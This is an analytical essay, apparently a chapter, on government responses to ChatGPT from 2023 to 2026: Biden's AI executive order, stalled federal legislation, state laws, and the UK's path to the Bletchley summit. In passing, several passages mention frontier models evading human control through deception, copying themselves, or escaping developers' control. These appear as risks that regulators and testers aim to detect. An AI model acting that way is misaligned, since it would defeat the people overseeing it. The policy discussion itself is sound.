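On Thursday 26 October (day 330), Biden went through the text of the order with his aides. They had set aside 30 minutes but took 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. He signed the order the following Monday. Harris was due to attend the Bletchley summit, which opened two days later, and the White House probably chose the date partly so that she could go with the order finished.

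### What developers had to report

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), consists of instructions to agencies. The main exception is section 4.2, which directs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that develop, or intend to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. A model counted as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and performed well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception.

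Companies had to tell the government, on a continuing basis:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Nobody can easily tell in advance whether a model will be good at designing weapons, so the order used a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations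 per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections.

*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calculates that the general threshold was some 318 times the roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. It also gives the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster of about 50,000 chips would reach the cluster threshold and could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they are far less efficient.

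The reporting threshold was deliberately high. An official said at a briefing that it would miss the models of the day but probably catch the next generation, according to a report that Morrison Foerster cites. The order therefore apparently required no report on ChatGPT. This made sense if the aim was to avoid surprise, because developers have to know roughly how much computing a model will need before they start training it, and the government could ask about the model then. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. Morrison Foerster also expected some developers to stop just short of the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below American export limits.

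Section 4.2 called for the results of safety tests but did not plainly oblige companies to run any. It also gave the government no power to stop a release, however bad the results. This was milder than some descriptions of the section. Buchanan, for example, said that it held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests".

### Tasks and deadlines for agencies

An official told reporters that agencies would carry out their tasks within 90 to 365 days, with the security items due first. But the law firm Akin Gump found deadlines as short as 30 days (*President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*). The table lists some of the main safety and security tasks.

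| Deadline | Last day | Body responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28 January 2024 (day 424) | Commerce Department | Require the reports on models and clusters; propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers |
| 150 days | 28 March 2024 (day 484) | Treasury | Report on how financial firms can manage cybersecurity risks from AI |
| 180 days | 27 April 2024 (day 514) | Homeland Security | Work the federal AI risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure |
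| 270 days | 26 July 2024 (day 604) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Write guidelines for red-team tests |
| 270 days | 26 July 2024 (day 604) | Energy Department | Plan tools that test whether models can help with nuclear, biological and other threats |

Companies' first reports could be due six months before the guidelines on how to test. Until the guidelines came out, the drafters asked companies for the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

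These deadlines also mean that only the decision lag ended on day 334. For many subjects, Biden had decided only that an agency should work out what to do. The rules for cloud companies were at an even earlier stage, because the Commerce Department had 90 days just to propose them.

### Why Biden could act without Congress, and where his power ended

A president may direct the departments of the executive branch, so Biden could give the Treasury a deadline without a vote. But an executive order binds private companies only if the president can point to a power granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress.

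Biden relied on two statutes. He used the Defense Production Act for the reports on models and clusters. Congress passed this act in 1950, after the Korean War began, and has renewed it more than fifty times. It gives presidents considerable influence over industry for national defence. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the rules on cloud companies. It allows measures against foreign threats once a president has declared an emergency, as President Obama did in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Arnold & Porter (2023), another law firm, notes that earlier presidents had already used this law against cyberattacks, so that part of the order was fairly conventional.

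The Defense Production Act was the bolder choice. Its definition of "national defense" is broad and includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons fits that definition reasonably well, but it is less obvious that a model fits merely because its training passed a certain number of computing operations. In Biden's favour, he used a modest part of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, later noted in a commentary that he relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, and not Title I, which lets it compel companies to act.

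The president had limited power to regulate AI by executive order. Buchanan said existing law did not let the government make companies publish the sources of their training data, watermark AI-generated content or meet higher security standards. He thought Congress ultimately had to decide what the government could compel. The order could only "encourage" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act. Congress could also narrow the Defense Production Act at any time, and a later president could cancel the order with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

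The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed the alternatives to the Defense Production Act, including export controls, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. It concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, so Biden's lawyers had not overlooked a much stronger power. They might have been able to use the Act earlier, though, since it was as available in April as in October.

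### Quick, late or overreaching?

People who worked in the administration mostly describe its response as fast. "People are moving faster than they normally do," Prabhakar told CNN in June 2023. In NPR's *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office and overseen the Blueprint, said the government "can move much more quickly and did". The reporter, Deepa Shivaram, adds that Biden's actions on AI all came out within about six months, much faster than the government's earlier responses to large technology companies.

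The six-month figure is correct when counted from the meeting with the chief executives, 179 days before the signing. But it leaves out the 155 days between ChatGPT's release and that meeting, almost half of the total. The comparison with social media, which officials often made themselves, is also a low standard, since by their own account Washington had failed to regulate it early on. Zients had set a higher standard when he told CNN, "You've got to measure time in weeks." The order came nearly 48 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

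Still, Nelson has a point. After the meeting with the chief executives, the staff took less than three months to get commitments from seven companies and a little over three more to finish an order for some fifty agencies. Critics who thought the White House was late have their strongest evidence in the winter of 2022 to 2023, when tens of millions of people were trying ChatGPT and the president's senior staff had apparently not yet begun regular meetings about it. Some of these critics were AI policy advisers who had always wanted the subject to get more attention, and by June they were pleased with the change.

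Other critics thought Biden had gone too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, objected that he had based requirements for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that stretching emergency powers like this endangers their use in real emergencies, and that Congress should consider reforms before renewing the Act. The objection is mainly about precedent, since a few reports were a light burden for companies of this size. If a president may demand information about any technology that could one day threaten security, it is hard to say which industries would be exempt.

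Supporters could answer that Congress had passed nothing. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes Biden's reliance on executive power to this inaction and raises concerns about the understaffed agencies that had to carry out the order. The two criticisms also conflict, because a firmer legal basis would have required waiting for a statute, which would have delayed the order further. Biden did not regard the order as a substitute for legislation, and the day after signing it he invited four leading senators to the Oval Office to discuss a bill.

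## Why did Congress hold hearings within six months and pass no law?

Congress never passed a bill of the kind Biden discussed with the four senators. In early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the United States still had no general federal law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December (day 1,463) that states were regulating AI in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Congress has passed narrower laws that touch on AI, such as on sexual deepfakes, but none that sets safety rules for the developers of the largest models. Its members noticed ChatGPT about as early as the White House did, but their decision lag has not ended.

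### From a ChatGPT resolution to a Senate hearing

On 26 January 2023 (day 57), Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT. According to his office's announcement, *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told the program to write as Ted Lieu and express general support for Congress focusing on AI. It produced 168 words. Another House Democrat gave a floor speech written by ChatGPT the same week, according to Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023). The House sent Lieu's resolution to its Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HR66* (2023), which tracks it, lists no later step.

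Committee hearings followed in March. The best-known one took place on 16 May (day 167), before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of an imitation of his voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

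John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape the developer's control. Independent auditors would check whether companies complied. Altman told another senator that he had more powerful future systems in mind. His licensing rule, like the reporting threshold in Biden's later order, would probably not have covered ChatGPT as it was then.

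Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery opposed a new agency. She preferred rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who favoured both an agency and a licence, could not understand how IBM could call the technology transformative and still see no need for a regulator.

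Senators from both parties kept bringing up social media. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with social media and had failed to seize the moment. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said it had "demonstrably failed" to regulate those companies and must not be as late with generative AI. Several senators blamed Section 230, the law that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said it had approved four bills on the abuse of children online only the week before, though the issue had waited almost two decades. He added that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down.

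This regret was probably sincere, but it did little to help senators decide what to write into a law. They agreed that Congress should act, but apparently agreed on little else. In one session they raised songwriters' copyright, false information about polling places, the survival of local newspapers, job losses, drones that choose their own targets and the quality of AI in languages other than English. Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast tool. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might still rush into regulation that hurt it.

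### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, tried to deal with the lack of understanding first. He published a framework for AI legislation in June 2023, held nine closed "Insight Forums" between September and December, and released a roadmap with three colleagues in May 2024. The forums were meant to give senators some grasp of how the technology worked and what the industry thought most needed regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023).

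The same article lists three leading bills at the end of 2023. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, proposed a system of transparency and certification through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The second bill addressed only AI access to nuclear weapons, and the third only deepfakes. Schumer said he would start pushing for legislation in January 2024, with election deepfakes as his top priority.

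The roadmap published four months later made recommendations to the Senate's committees but contained no bill. Eleven months had passed since the framework, about as long as the White House had taken to go from ChatGPT's release to a signed order. Schumer's approach may have left senators better informed, and a law on AI that half of them did not understand might well have been a bad one. But the approach took up most of the period in which the subject was new, and then returned the drafting to the committees that would have done it anyway.

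### How a bill gets stuck

A House bill goes to every committee with authority over part of its subject, which is awkward for a technology with so many uses. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and workforce training as well as the safety of large models. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills.

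The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in the summer. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, its first formal authorisation from Congress. The committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September no bill from the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who called it "a frustratingly slow process", hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

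In the Senate, a minority can also prevent a vote by prolonging debate, unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end it. The only quick way around this is unanimous consent, by which the Senate passes a bill immediately if nobody objects. Kennedy tried it on 16 September 2026 (day 1,386) with a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch", which the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul worried about burdening ordinary products, such as software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy, who had warned in 2023 that Congress might regulate AI before it understood it, refused because another study would mean more delay.

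Apparently no general bill on AI safety has got far enough to fail under the Senate's 60-vote rule, but the rule matters earlier, when members are drafting. A bill needs support from both parties to get 60 votes, and the parties disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption).

Technology companies and many Republicans want one national standard. In 2025 supporters put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which was exempt from the 60-vote rule. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The milder June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use them. In return, the largest developers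 would have had to undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious safety incidents. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI". His objection seems fair, given that GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, answered that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small firms. Trahan now proposes a possible compromise, "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. But companies would lose most of what they wanted from a federal law, because they would still have to follow different rules in different states.

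The effect of lobbying is harder to judge, because companies have asked for regulation while fighting particular provisions. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes one case where lobbying may have worked. A draft of the defence law for 2026 would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling abroad. The requirement had supporters in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it and negotiators removed it. This does not prove that Nvidia's opposition was the reason. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena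 that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Lobbying may therefore better explain why preemption keeps appearing in these bills than why no law has passed.

Finally, elections take up much of a two-year Congress. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had practically run out of time to act before the November midterms. Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the vote, and probably also in the lame duck weeks between the election and the new Congress. That same day, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a scheduled recess and vote on AI safeguards. Unpassed bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors must reintroduce them and take them through committee again.

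### What the states passed

Most states also began by trying to understand the technology, according to Pluribus News' *How states responded to AI in 2023* (2023). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, about 1,034 days after ChatGPT's release and a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The signed law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois with a law on audits in 2026.

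These laws came sooner than a federal one, but they were not fast. Newsom signed California's 700 days after Biden signed his executive order. States had some advantages over Congress. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and state legislatures do not have the Senate's 60-vote rule. There are also fifty states, so a proposal that fails in one may pass in another. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 per cent) became law. The count covers all kinds of AI bills, few of which concern frontier models. For Congress, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) gives only "dozens" of AI bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow.

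Not all state laws have lasted. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new text dropped important safety and testing requirements.

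### Federal law in December 2026

| Date | Day | Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | 57 | Lieu's resolution | No recorded action after referral to committee |
| 1 July 2025 | 944 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,282 | Draft Great American AI Act | Authors split it into 11 bills; some cleared committee |
| 23 July 2026 | 1,331 | FRONTIER Act | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
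| 16 September 2026 | 1,386 | Kennedy's kill switch bill | One senator's objection blocked it |

The FRONTIER Act contains the safety part of the June draft and comes closest to a general law on frontier AI. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's main duties, with more required of larger developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Altman had recommended independent audits to the Senate 1,164 days before the bill was introduced,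 but the licence he proposed is not among its main provisions.

In November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. This will probably bring more hearings and subpoenas, but a law is less certain. Even if all 56 Democratic senators back a bill, it will need four Republican votes to meet the 60-vote rule, and President Trump can veto it. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, preemption will become much less likely, and narrower bills that both parties support, on children's online safety and chip exports, have better odds. Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes, according to the same analysis.

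They also disagree about which committees should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, which might avoid the problem of eight committees. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the panel to protect their own authority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan may go ahead with her new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Unless the bill passes in the last weeks of this Congress, she will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

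## How did Britain get from a light-touch white paper to the Bletchley summit in seven months?

The British government avoided the difficulties that Congress faced by not trying to pass a law. On 29 March 2023 (day 119), it published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, proposing to leave AI to existing regulators. On 1 November (day 336), it opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In between, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, kept the white paper's approach and added a separate policy for the most capable models, which required money, staff and diplomacy but no vote in Parliament.

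### What the white paper proposed

The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles: AI should be safe and secure, it should be reasonably transparent, it should be fair, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, would apply the principles in their own fields. The government would not create a new AI regulator, and the principles would at first have no legal force. Ministers expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of the principles, unless monitoring showed that the arrangement worked without one. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses.

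This approach regulates the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan pointed out that a chatbot presents very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. Foundation models were difficult to fit into this approach, as they were into the European Commission's original proposal, because they have so many uses. Officials acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit. Yet in the white paper, published 15 days after GPT-4 came out, they gave foundation models only a short section of seven numbered paragraphs and a case study, and concluded that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action".

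In the white paper, officials suggested that the government could monitor the computing power used to train large language models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. Biden imposed a similar duty 215 days later. Officials also listed existential risks from artificial general intelligence among the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central unit should watch. These two ideas would soon dominate discussion of frontier AI, but ministers did not treat either as urgent at the time.

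The white paper had a much slower timetable than the summit. Consultation ran until 21 June, and the government planned to publish its response and a roadmap within six months of the white paper, according to JD Supra's *The UK's new AI proposals*. The first arrangements for central monitoring would follow in the six months after that. The government's response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* came after the summit, since it describes the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at Bletchley, as already set up.

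One regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), did move promptly. It started a review of foundation models on 4 May and published its first report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September, proposing principles for keeping the market competitive and protecting consumers. This was how the white paper's approach was meant to work, but a competition authority has no particular reason to examine whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an academic assessment from May, argued that leaving AI to separate regulators could produce rules suited to each field, but expressed concern about the government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation.

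### A taskforce changes its purpose

The government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March, in an update of its foreign and defence policy. The worry then was mostly about falling behind. Tech Monitor reported that Adrian Joseph, an executive at the telecoms company BT who sat on the government's AI Council, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models.

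On 24 April (day 145), Sunak and Donelan gave the taskforce £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The aims were "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption. Safety also featured, largely as a way to win enough public trust for people to use the technology. The Cabinet had discussed AI the week before and agreed that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation. If that meeting marks the end of Britain's recognition lag, the lag was about 140 days, somewhat longer than the White House's.

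A month later, Sunak's concerns had changed. On 24 May (day 175), he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They reported in a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which would also develop approaches to AI safety for other countries to draw on.

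The best account of the meeting is TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of it. The conversation began politely with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

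The dates in this account do not fit together. When the government announced the summit on 7 June, it said that experts had issued this warning "last week", which was after the meeting. Perhaps the executives had already signed the declaration and Sunak knew about it before it came out, or perhaps TIME's sources confused two conversations. If they did, it is also less certain that he issued the invitations on 24 May.

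Critics of the summit later suspected that the companies had talked Sunak into it. If TIME's account is broadly right, he raised the subject himself, but he had apparently been listening to the developers' public statements. In a speech to a London technology conference on 12 June, he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. He was probably persuaded at least in part by the developers he then pressed for access to their models.

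Sunak may also have had political motives. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, suggested that Sunak might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, with perhaps less than a year left in office. But Gill also thought Sunak should be taken at his word, since a conference on AI safety was unlikely to win many votes.

### From the announcement to the opening

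Sunak announced the summit on 7 June (day 189), during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a meeting of countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways of evaluating and monitoring the most serious risks. At the time, Sunak also wanted a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). Neither was among the results he announced at Bletchley.

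Eleven days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair the taskforce. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak promised him "authority and agility", and Hogarth described the job as a mission in the lead-up to the summit. On 7 September (day 281), the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. It still had the same £100 million as in April, but its purpose was now rather different.

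Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a senior official, led preparations for the summit. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the government, and had advised Sunak on the taskforce since April. In a statement to Parliament, ministers said the summit's objectives included working out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer and finding areas for joint research, such as how to evaluate what models can do.

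The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, noted in its response to the white paper consultation (*Written evidence submitted to DSIT*) that much had happened since March, including heightened concern about risks to society as a whole. Ministers began to act on those concerns separately from the consultation in June, while it was still open.

### Why this route was quick

Sunak could fund a taskforce, appoint its chair and send out invitations on the government's own authority. Ministers reported the results to Parliament a week after the summit, in a written statement on 9 November (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). At the summit, Sunak said that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, but that now was the time to move quickly without laws, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

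His personal backing also saved time. The taskforce reported directly to him and the technology secretary. The government modelled this arrangement on its 2020 Covid vaccine taskforce, which also had an outsider in charge, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. The comparison is somewhat generous to the AI taskforce, which had no equally clear measure of success, but the model gave officials a structure that had recently worked, so they did not have to invent one. Hogarth and Clifford both came from the technology world, and the taskforce's successor recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TIME.

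The companies had reasons to cooperate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices there in May. Hassabis and Amodei both praised the plan in the government's announcement. The government also asked the companies for little at first. Over the summer it asked for the weights of the leading models, so that officials could study them directly, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. TIME reports that they came to put good relations with the companies first, because antagonising them could mean losing access.

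In its June announcement, the government also credited Brexit, saying that it could now act "more quickly and agilely". This is true of the white paper, since an EU member would have had to apply the AI Act. But Brexit explains little about the summit, because any EU country could have funded a taskforce or invited heads of government to a conference. France agreed at Bletchley to host a later one.

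The Bletchley Declaration is a partial exception to the pattern that texts take longer when more governments have to agree on them. Twenty-eight countries and the EU accepted it within 147 days of the summit's announcement. The British government published it on the summit's first morning, so diplomats must have settled the wording beforehand. A large group can seemingly agree quickly if the text requires almost nothing of its members.

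Britain moved quickly by the standard of its own white paper, but less so compared with the United States. The summit began 161 days after Sunak met the three executives. The White House took 179 days to get from a similar meeting to the executive order, which was a far larger piece of work than the summit.

### What Bletchley produced

Sunak listed four results of the summit in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which is the main British summary of them. The table lists the testing agreement separately from the new institute that was meant to carry it out.

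| Result | Who agreed | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | AI poses near-term and longer-term risks, developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, and countries will cooperate | Any limits on models, or penalties |
| Testing before release | "Like-minded" governments and AI companies | To work together on testing new models | What access testers would get |
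| Scientific report | Countries at the summit | To nominate experts for a report on the state of AI science | What governments should do with its findings |
| AI Safety Institute | British government | To make the taskforce a permanent body that tests advanced models | Any power over companies |
| Further summits | South Korea and France | To host meetings in 2024 | What those meetings should decide |

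None of this created an enforceable duty. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reports that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits. A company that released a dangerous model would at most have broken a promise, and a government that ignored the declaration would have faced some embarrassment.

The declaration's signatories, who included the United States, China and India, were probably more notable than its contents. Sunak said that some people had advised him not to invite China and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it, and that both groups were wrong. He was right about the declaration, but China did not join the agreement on testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described that agreement as one between a Western subset of the governments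 and large American technology companies.

Sunak emphasised that agreement more than any other result, but it is unclear how much of it was new. He had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo could not establish how the November agreement differed, if it did, or whether governments would receive model weights or only access to models running on the companies' computers. The most obvious change was that other governments had joined.

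The scientific report had a clearer purpose. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research so that governments can argue from the same facts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, agreed to chair the first report. The countries present agreed to nominate experts, a modest commitment that addressed a gap in knowledge. Officials had acknowledged in the white paper that researchers disagreed about what foundation models could do and how dangerous they were.

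The AI Safety Institute was the most substantial result because it had money and staff from the start. Sunak had announced it on 26 October at the Royal Society, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The United States announced its own institute during the summit, but TIME reported that the British one had around ten times as much money. A year later, ten similar bodies existed around the world, according to the British institute's review of its work.

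The institute's staff test whether models can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their developers' control. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was not good enough to rule out all risks, so the institute can find dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* says the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, so it cannot order a company to fix what it finds. It has since tested several models before release, always by agreement with the developer. The Labour Party promised binding rules before winning the 2024 election, but had not brought them to Parliament by January 2025.

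### Objections to the summit

Many of the complaints were about who attended. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society groups at a supposedly global conversation came from the United States and Britain. She added that most of the important decisions were opaque even to those who attended. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that industry had completely captured the conversation. She feared the result would be regulation that protected large companies from competitors.

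Martin answered some of these points in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that the summit had room for just over a hundred people and that their views varied widely. He considered China's presence essential to any set of global principles. Britain had not competed with other countries to host the summit, so without Britain there would have been none, which he thought would have been worse. But he accepted that countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil would want more say, and that regulation could entrench the American and Chinese technology giants.

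A small meeting is easier to arrange in five months, so the short timetable explains some of the narrowness. It does not explain why the civil society delegates came mostly from two countries. Kak's charge of capture is harder to assess. The government asked the companies for their model weights, which they strongly opposed, and a captured government would have been unlikely to do that. But it gave way soon afterwards, and its officials concluded that they depended on the companies' goodwill. Industry may have had more influence over what Sunak could get than over what he wanted.

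The government also faced criticism from experts who told Computer Weekly, for *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, that it paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing. Martin partly agreed. He recalled that governments had once devoted much effort to a feared "Cyber Pearl Harbor", while ordinary software flaws led to theft and disruption every day. He placed himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a set of separate problems that people can manage, and he feared that talk of extinction would divert effort from those problems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued before the summit that building something cleverer than humans could lead to their extinction.

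The government could say in its defence that the declaration also covers near-term harms. Kak welcomed this and said that the scope seemed to have widened late in the preparations. Gill also thought that governments should attend to unlikely disasters, as Covid had shown. Martin's analogy holds only if extreme AI risks are as remote as he believed the great cyber attack had been, and nobody at Bletchley could know that. But the critics were right about where the money went, because the institute concentrated on severe risks. There was a practical case for this, since regulators already dealt with privacy and discrimination but none tested whether models could help with biological weapons.

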